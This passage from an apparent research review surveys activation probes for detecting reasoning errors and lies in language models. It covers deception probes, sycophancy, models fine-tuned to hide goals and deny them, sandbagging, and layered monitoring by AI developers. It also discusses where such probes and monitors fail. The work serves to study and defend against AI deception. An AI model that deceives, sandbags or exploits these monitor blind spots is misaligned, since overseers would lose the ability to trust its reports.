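The scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that the average gap between score and success rate stayed below 0.1, but their detailed results range from 0.01 to 0.14, with the largest gaps mostly on AIME.

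The next table shows the AUROC of probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B when Zhang and colleagues tested them on other kinds of question.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K transferred well to MATH, and vice versa. The logic probe also ranked mathematical answers fairly well, but its calibration gap grew to between 0.17 and 0.31, so a cut-off chosen on logic problems could fail on mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to logic looks worse, though even the probe trained on logic scored only 0.67 on logic problems. The results also vary by model, and in QwQ-32B the MATH probe scored just 0.55 on GSM8K.

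*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) offers a possible reason for such failures. It argues that the truth signal during reasoning depends on what the model is doing, such as making a plan or recalling a fact, so a single linear probe can't read all of it well.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the existence of a truth signal for answers a model has worked out. They did not train a probe on recalled facts alone, so they didn't test whether such a probe can read that signal. They also didn't separate slips from wrong set-ups. The labels cover both kinds of mistake, so a probe could have learned to detect both or only the more common one.

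A developer can use such a probe to stop a model from thinking longer than necessary. When Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer the probe scored above 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy was 88.2% instead of 88.6%. With a cut-off of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. This use is easier than error detection because the probe only has to identify some of the correct answers with high confidence.

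The same kind of probe worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of thought. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may acquire the signal in training. However, the non-reasoning model gave one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with over 6,000 for the reasoning model.

### Following changes across layers

Most probes read one layer, where the vectors contain a lot of information about the words in the text. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tried to remove some of it by looking only at what each layer changes. If a token's vector is (5, 1) before a layer and (5, 3) after it, the change is (0, 2), so subtracting removes the 5, which might represent the word itself.

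They calculated these changes for every token at every layer and fed them in order into an LSTM, a small neural network for sequences. The LSTM learned to classify candidate answers to multiple-choice questions as correct or incorrect. On Llama-3.1-8B, an LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, averaged 79.3% accuracy on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe at the middle layer.

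Much of this advantage comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where the LSTM scored 96.9% and the linear probe 55.5%. The LSTM's score is surprising, because an LSTM trained on BoolQ scored only 85.1% on it. Without BoolQ, the LSTM averages 76.8% and the linear probe 72.6%.

It is also unclear how much the changes matter. An LSTM that read the ordinary activations did even better after training on ARC-Challenge, averaging 83.6%, but did worse after training on another science dataset. Restricting the LSTM to the middle layer cut its average to 70.4%, about the same as the linear probe's. Most of the benefit with ARC-Challenge therefore seems to come from reading many layers.

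Damirchi and colleagues test their method on science, common sense and reading comprehension by having the model read answers that someone else wrote. They leave the model's own multi-step reasoning to future work. Their method might help with calculations, where the useful information appears late and in a different form at each stage, but this is untested.

### Confident and hesitant errors

If probes, like people, tend to rate answers that come easily as true, they should miss fluent errors more often than hesitant ones. The closest measurement comes from Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They gave hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then cut each failed solution at several points and had the model continue from each point, usually 8 or 16 times,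 to see how often it reached the right answer.

In a near miss, more than 10% of continuations from the end of the failed reasoning still succeeded, so the model hadn't fully settled on its wrong answer. In other cases, some continuations succeeded up to a particular step, after which almost all failed. On the remaining problems, almost all continuations failed even from the start.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. They counted an error as missed if the probe gave the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being correct. For the larger model, the probe missed 47% of near misses but 81% of errors that a single step had made irreversible. It missed a similar share of errors on problems that the model could almost never solve. The probe was well calibrated overall, but a well-calibrated probe can still miss many errors when most answers are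 correct.

After the researchers adjusted for difficulty, length and other differences, near misses and irreversible errors still differed by 12.5 percentage points in the larger model. In the smaller model, they differed by 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum effect set in advance.

This fits the prediction from human confidence, but it depends on how the probe is trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same layers, using the success rates of the continuations as labels. In pairs containing an irreversible error and a near miss, the first probe rated the irreversible error more likely to be correct 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. The activations therefore contain information that can help catch settled errors, but the usual training didn't make good use of it. The probes also differed in other aspects of training, so the new labels may not fully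 explain the improvement.

The experiment didn't measure how quickly or easily the model reached its answer, so an irreversible error isn't necessarily a fluent one. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked or checked its work, had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the probe. If the probe partly relies on the same signs of doubt, it would tend to miss errors that the model makes without showing doubt.

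Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their models' stated confidence was almost the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). Yet a linear probe separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 in a DeepSeek reasoning model. A probe can therefore flag errors even when the model's stated confidence is high.

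But much of that success may come from detecting hard problems. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the probe's average scores for the two differed by 0.55 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-3B. If the scores are roughly normal, this corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65. The DeepSeek model showed no significant difference, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions. The probe also did poorly when used to choose among 12 solutions to a problem. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for taking the most common answer.

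Some evidence suggests that probes with standard training miss settled errors more often, but the idea that fluency causes this is still a conjecture. A direct test would compare errors that a model repeats on every attempt with errors that vary, on problems of similar difficulty. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses part of this design. It trains probes on equal numbers of repeated and varying errors, so a difference in how well they detect the two kinds can't come from the amount of training data.

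### Errors the model never represents

A probe's score depends only on the activations it reads. Suppose a model misreads "half as many" so completely that its activations at the answer are the same as if the question had said "twice as many". The probe must give the answer 144 the same score for both questions, although 144 is correct only for "twice as many". Training the probe further can't fix this, because the activations it reads are identical.

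Real misreadings may be less complete. The word "half" is still in the text, and some information about it may remain in the activations. If so, a researcher could copy the design of Sun and colleagues, with one probe for the number the model is using and another for the number the question implies. The detector would compare the two, so the model wouldn't need to represent its answer as wrong, but it would still need to represent the correct number somewhere.

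A probe can also predict some errors just from how hard a type of problem is for the model, without detecting the particular mistake. Such a probe would also flag correct answers to similar problems.

Writing out its working can give the model another chance to represent the error. Once the model has written a sum, the result enters at the first layer, and the model can use it when processing every later token. This resembles Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, in which they fed late activations back into an early layer. Reasoning models get many such chances. In Zhang and colleagues' data, R1-Distill-Llama-8B stated an intermediate answer about seven times per GSM8K problem.

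To catch the slip, the model has to add 48 and 24 again instead of checking whether 74 appears twice. To catch the wrong set-up, it has to return to the question and compare 96 clips with the phrase "half as many". If it detects the conflict, a probe at a later token may be able to pick that up. If it misreads the phrase again, its written working will look consistent however often it checks.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often mistakes pass a related check that doesn't use activations. The check changes a number in the question and tests whether the model's new answer follows from the procedure in its original working. If the number of clips in April is changed to 60, a model that doubles again would answer 180, as its original working predicts, and would pass. Of the 579 wrong solutions that the check could test, 95 (16.4%) passed. The paper warns that the check would be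 less useful for a model that makes more systematic errors.

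## Can a probe catch a deliberate falsehood about something the model worked out?

Suppose a company has revenue of 412 and costs of 437, and a manager asks a model to write a cheerful summary for investors. The company lost 25, but the summary could suggest a profit in at least three ways. The model might calculate the loss and report a profit anyway. It might report a profit without doing the subtraction, perhaps because cheerful summaries usually mention one. Or it might write only that the company brought in 412, which is true but leaves out the costs.

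| | Hidden loss | No subtraction | Misleading truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "The company made a profit." | "The company made a profit." | "The company brought in 412." |
| Is the loss in the activations? | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Probe for statement truth | Could flag the summary | Has no result to compare it with | Should pass the summary |
| Probe for intent to mislead | Could flag the summary | Could flag it if the model means to mislead | Could flag the summary |

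Only the hidden loss is a deliberate falsehood. If the model never subtracted, it didn't represent its statement as false, so by the definition used so far it made an honest error, though a careless one.

The misleading summary contains no falsehood. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, deliberately exclude such cases. They train probes to detect "knowing falsehoods" (statements the model believes to be false), not deceptive intent. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) treats omission and fabrication as separate types of deception and probes for each. A probe for omission would suit the misleading summary better than a truth probe.

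### Did the model do the subtraction?

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, so they have to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: the model has read text that clearly shows a statement is false, it consistently gives the right answer when nothing pushes it towards the wrong one, or researchers have trained the belief into it.

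None of this shows that a model did a particular calculation while it was writing. A model can tell from the figures 412 and 437 that the company made a loss only if it subtracts one from the other. If asked neutrally whether the company made a profit, it will probably subtract and say no. That shows it can work out the answer, but not that it had done so when it wrote the summary. The neutral questions that Ren and colleagues used to measure honesty have the same limitation when the answer requires a calculation.

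A model that states a falsehood is more likely to have the true answer available if it can recall that answer than if it has to compute it. Geva and colleagues found that models gather information about a familiar subject as soon as they have read its name, so a model that reads "Paris" has probably retrieved the fact that Paris is in France, whatever it goes on to write. It is less likely to subtract two numbers unless the task requires the difference.

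A false figure can suggest that the model computed the true one. If the true result is a loss of 25 and the summary reports "a profit of 25", the model almost certainly did the subtraction, because it would be unlikely to produce that number by chance. It could report "a profit of 60" without doing the subtraction. To compare these cases, researchers could tell a model to reverse the sign of the true result in half of the cases and to invent a profit in the other half. They could then train a probe to read the true result from the activations and check how often it can do so in each half.

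### Models trained to give wrong sums

An early experiment used wrong answers that depended on the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it contained "Bob". For addition, they had to label an equation "True" or "False". With "Bob" in the prompt, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They should therefore reject 37 + 15 = 52 and accept 37 + 15 = 62, which requires at least part of the correct sum.

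Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling. The table shows how much of that gap two simpler methods recovered on some of the tasks.

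| Task | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 90% | 78% |
| Is a review positive or negative? | 82% | 74% |
| Science questions | 43% | 39% |
| Addition | 74% | 87% |
| Multiplication | 73% | 74% |
| Subtraction | 51% | 68% |

Probes did about as well on arithmetic as on the other tasks. This is good evidence that a probe can detect whether a sum is correct while the model gives the wrong verdict on it. However, Mallen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task, so the addition probe was trained on labelled sums. The results don't show that a probe trained on recalled facts would work on sums.

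The addition test is also easier for the probe, because the model needs the correct sum to produce the wrong answer. In the hemisphere question, by contrast, Bob's answer depends on whether the city is in the eastern half of the world, so the model could produce it without knowing how far north the city is. The probe could still read the correct answer, as we would expect if models recall facts about a city whether or not they need them. The addition test can't show whether a model also computes a sum it doesn't need.

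Some of the prompts ask what Bob thinks, so a wrong answer about the city may be a correct report of Bob's opinion. These models may therefore have been answering in character rather than trying to make a user believe something false.

The choice of layer mattered here too. Probes at middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but probes at later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. The later layers still held the information, because when Mallen and colleagues trained a new probe on the last layer with correct labels for Bob's prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. A developer who wants to catch lies has no such labels, so Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well as at its best layer.

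They also tried a detector that needs no examples of false answers. It combines the probe scores from every layer and measures how far they are from the usual pattern for easy Alice questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94, and did almost perfectly on arithmetic. The detector may have responded partly to the names, but they can't explain everything, because it did worse on the three sets where the model behaved almost the same for Alice and Bob, even though the names still differed.

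*Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on this work by replacing the outside classifier with a second persona trained into the model. This persona has direct access to the model's internal states and can describe them in words.

### Truth or the instructed answer?

Telling a model to lie creates a new problem for the researcher, because the model's answer becomes the opposite of the truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked them to answer "True" or "False". In one prompt they told the model to be honest, in another they didn't mention honesty, and in a third they told it to be deceptive and judge the statement incorrectly.

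The deceptive prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. On comparisons of two numbers, the closest these tests come to arithmetic, accuracy fell from 90% to 31%. Long and colleagues write that all the models readily followed the instruction, but Mistral-7B still judged 92% of the simple statements correctly.

They then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Gemma model to predict the verdict under each prompt. The probes were highly accurate under all three prompts, and did best at around layer 14 in the Llama model and layer 21 in the Gemma model. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and switches the answer in its later layers. Ying and colleagues instead conclude from the same experiment that probes track the instructed output rather than the truth.

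The accuracy of these probes can't show which of them is right. If a model always follows the instruction to lie, it answers "False" to every true statement and "True" to every false one. A probe can then predict the answer from the model's representation of the statement's truth, with the sign reversed, or from its representation of the answer itself. Training a new probe for each prompt allows either, because logistic regression fits whichever sign matches the labels.

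To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's answer, researchers can train it on honest answers and apply it, unchanged, when the model is instructed to deceive. Its AUROC for separating true from false statements should stay high if it follows the truth and fall towards 0 if it follows the answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting the results of such a fixed probe alongside those of retrained ones. Mallen and colleagues used this design in their test with Alice and Bob, where probes at middle layers tended to follow the truth.

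Long and colleagues also found that the deceptive prompt changes the activations a lot. In the Llama model, the sharpest changes on statements about cities were around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral prompts produced similar activations. A probe could therefore learn to detect the instruction to deceive without detecting whether a particular statement is true.

### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

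This concern applies to a common type of deception probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of models instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* describes how they then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceives without being told to, including insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than it can).

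Ying and colleagues report that the training data consisted of claims about empirical facts. None of the scenarios is mainly about a calculation, though sandbagging could include one if the model deliberately gets a sum wrong. A lie about insider trading concerns the model's own conduct, which it doesn't have to calculate. In Ying and colleagues' own experiments, the first general truth direction classified the insider-trading examples perfectly but did worst on logical claims. Success on realistic lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on conclusions that require reasoning.

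There is also a difference between having an instruction to lie and actually lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when honest and deceptive instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d<sub>honest</sub>) + d<sub>deceptive</sub>]

Suppose a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, its behavior matches the instruction in ½ × (0.9 + 0.7) = 80% of cases. A probe that detects the instruction perfectly would be wrong about whether the model lied in the other 20%. In the paper's deception game, probes trained on such instructions did not rank the model's actual lies consistently.

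In the company example, such a probe might react to the manager's request for a cheerful summary. It could then flag all three misleading summaries, but also an honest one that reports the loss in a cheerful tone.

### What the model has just read

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied how earlier sentences affect a probe's score for a later one. In one of their datasets, the model reads two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. It then reads an answer to the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises support the answer "December" and contradict "June".

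A logistic regression probe for Llama-2-7B was trained on questions without premises. When the test questions also had no premises, the probe gave the answers an average probability of 0.50. The average rose to 0.78 when premises supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when premises contradicted it. A probe can therefore respond to what follows from a text, even if its training contained no such inferences.

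But when Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, which should have made no difference, the same probe's score moved about as much as it did with the relevant premises. Including premises in the training data roughly halved this error. So if a probe's score changes after the model reads the company's accounts, that doesn't prove the model has drawn the right conclusion from them.

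The researchers also labelled some premises "incorrect" to test whether the model would accept the label or rely on its own evaluation. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to these labels than the base version. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent a text's claims as true, even when they conflict with the model's own evaluation. If so, the manager's remark could raise a probe's score for "The company made a profit" even though the figures show a loss.

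In another experiment, researchers moved the activations for the premises towards "false" in Llama-2-13B. The probability of the conclusions these premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. Truth directions may therefore play a causal role in inference, as well as reflecting its result. However, the researchers measured the effect with the probe instead of the model's answers, and the model may have memorised some of the science facts.

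### Giving in to an expert

Ying and colleagues came closer to testing lies about computed conclusions when they studied sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice questions from 25 subjects, including mathematics, physics, formal logic, anatomy and virology. They then repeated each question, adding the user's preferred answer and a short biography of the user, such as a data scientist with a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's.

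Each lie has a matching honest reply to the same question and biography, but there the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell the lie from the honest reply by detecting agreement. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55.

Some of these "lies" may be sincere changes of mind, since an expert's opinion is evidence. The model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases overall, and less often when it had been confident or correct, as we would expect if it weighed the user's opinion against its own. The probe results were similar when the data were limited to questions on which the model had initially been fairly confident. That makes it less likely that the probes failed just because the model had no clear view, but it doesn't rule out sincere changes of mind, because the model could have been fairly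 confident and still deferred to an expert.

The low score is also hard to interpret because the fact-trained probes evidently didn't detect whether answers were correct. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. In that version, every lie is a wrong answer and every honest reply is a right one, so a probe that detected correctness would have separated them even if there were no signal for lying. Perhaps the user's pressure changed the model's representation of the answer, or perhaps the probes wouldn't have worked on these questions anyway. Researchers could find out by testing the same probes on ordinary right and wrong answers to the same questions, without a user's opinion. Separate scores for mathematics and for subjects that rely more on recall, such as anatomy, would show whether calculation is the problem.

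The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the datasets together could separate the lies from the honest replies, so the activations do differ. But the probe could be detecting that the answer is wrong, that it conflicts with the model's original view, or that the user has proposed something unexpected. Only the first two would help catch a lie about a company's loss.

Chat training may have made these lies harder to detect with probes trained on facts. In another comparison, probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophancy data in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. For two pairs of Qwen models, a similar difference appeared only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the effect depends partly on how they trained the probe.

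### When the user expects a falsehood

Ying and colleagues also separated literal truth from what the user expects. They paired true and false statements with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because this prompt asks for false statements, they labelled the true ones as lies. People don't normally call a statement a lie if the speaker believes it, but this labelling helps show whether a probe tracks literal truth or the user's expectations.

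A probe that tracks literal truth should rank almost every pair backwards here, giving an AUROC near 0, while one that tracks the user's expectation should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. A probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which suggests that it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. If it had learned only that, it would have scored close to 0.

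As with sycophancy, a probe trained on all the data together did well. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's collection of facts, so the test doesn't cover calculations. Researchers could easily build a version with true and false equations.

### Newer probes and more varied lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on a similar test. They built a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. In many of the transcripts, a model gives an honest or dishonest answer and then replies "Yes" or "No" to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The transcript itself shows whether that reply is false.

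For the test, they chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint, an answer key that pointed to a different option. They compared replies in which the model switched to the hinted answer with replies in which it kept its own, excluding any that mentioned the key. After each reply, they asked the model, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" The probe's score was the difference between its readings for "Yes" and "No".

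Their most flexible probe, a small neural network that reads from many tokens and six layers, scored close to perfect on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. Ying and colleagues had also tested models that abandoned their own answers to multiple-choice questions, but the probes in that study scored about 0.55. The two experiments used different training data, types of probe and follow-up questions, any of which could explain the improvement.

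The follow-up question probably matters a lot. On the same Qwen models, the probabilities each model gave to admitting or denying the key's influence worked about as well as the probe, so the activations added little once the researchers had asked the right question. The probe had a clearer advantage on the smallest Qwen model and on two of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

It is less clear that the switched answers are lies. An answer key is strong evidence, so a model that follows it may believe the answer it gives. The follow-up question is also about what influenced the answer, not whether the answer is false, so even a model that trusts the key should admit that it would have answered differently without it. The probe's success shows that a model's activations can reveal a hint's effect on its answer, but it doesn't show that they still contain the answer the model rejected.

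Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes could separate false denials from true ones in eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for one whose hidden goal was to underperform at mathematics. They argue that this model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal when someone asks. When they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the prompt, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The probe was judging denials, which required no mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether it would detect a deliberately wrong calculation.

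Other recent evaluations have also focused on different kinds of lies:

- **Identity and knowledge.** The four test sets in *Beyond Liars' Bench* include models that claim to be human, deny knowing a user's gender, or give wrong answers about biosecurity and cybersecurity under pressure. None of them is built around a calculation.
- **Acting a part.** *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applies older probes to models that play characters with false beliefs. A probe that reads literal truth might flag such a character's statements, although the model is doing what the user asked.
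- **Types of deception.** *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses ten datasets that range from role-play to sandbagging, and compares the scores of probes trained for different types of deception. As its title suggests, it favours targeted probes over a universal one.

Researchers could test whether a probe catches lies about computed conclusions by giving a model a reason to misreport the result of a calculation and varying the number of steps. They would also need to confirm that the model had reached the right result before it wrote the false one. A good first step would be to probe the sandbagging model's wrong answers instead of its denials.

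### How developers use internal readouts

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal system for monitoring advanced models. Above them are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates and, finally, a human response. In such a system, a probe's score can prompt a closer look without proving that the model lied.

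Probes don't always add to what a monitor can learn from reading the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Parrack and colleagues (2025) as evidence that probes match or outperform text-based monitors on many tasks, but they also mention work in which access to a model's internals did not help an auditing agent. In the company example, a monitor that reads the accounts can do the subtraction itself and see that the summary is false. It would need a probe only to find out whether the model had also worked out the loss. If the accounts aren't in the text, or the calculation is too hard for the monitor, a probe could also help detect the falsehood.

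Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic expects to rely more on internal readouts because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model calculates the loss in its chain of thought, anyone who reads the text can see it, but a silent calculation leaves evidence only in the activations. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, often to find out what a model was "thinking" as it acted.

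Some internal readouts can show the content of an intermediate result, which a truth probe doesn't. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their preliminary tests, it was more reliable than two earlier versions at revealing the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. If such a readout showed "loss" or "25" just before the model wrote "profit", that would be good evidence that the model had done the subtraction. If it showed neither, the model might not have subtracted, or the readout might have missed the result.
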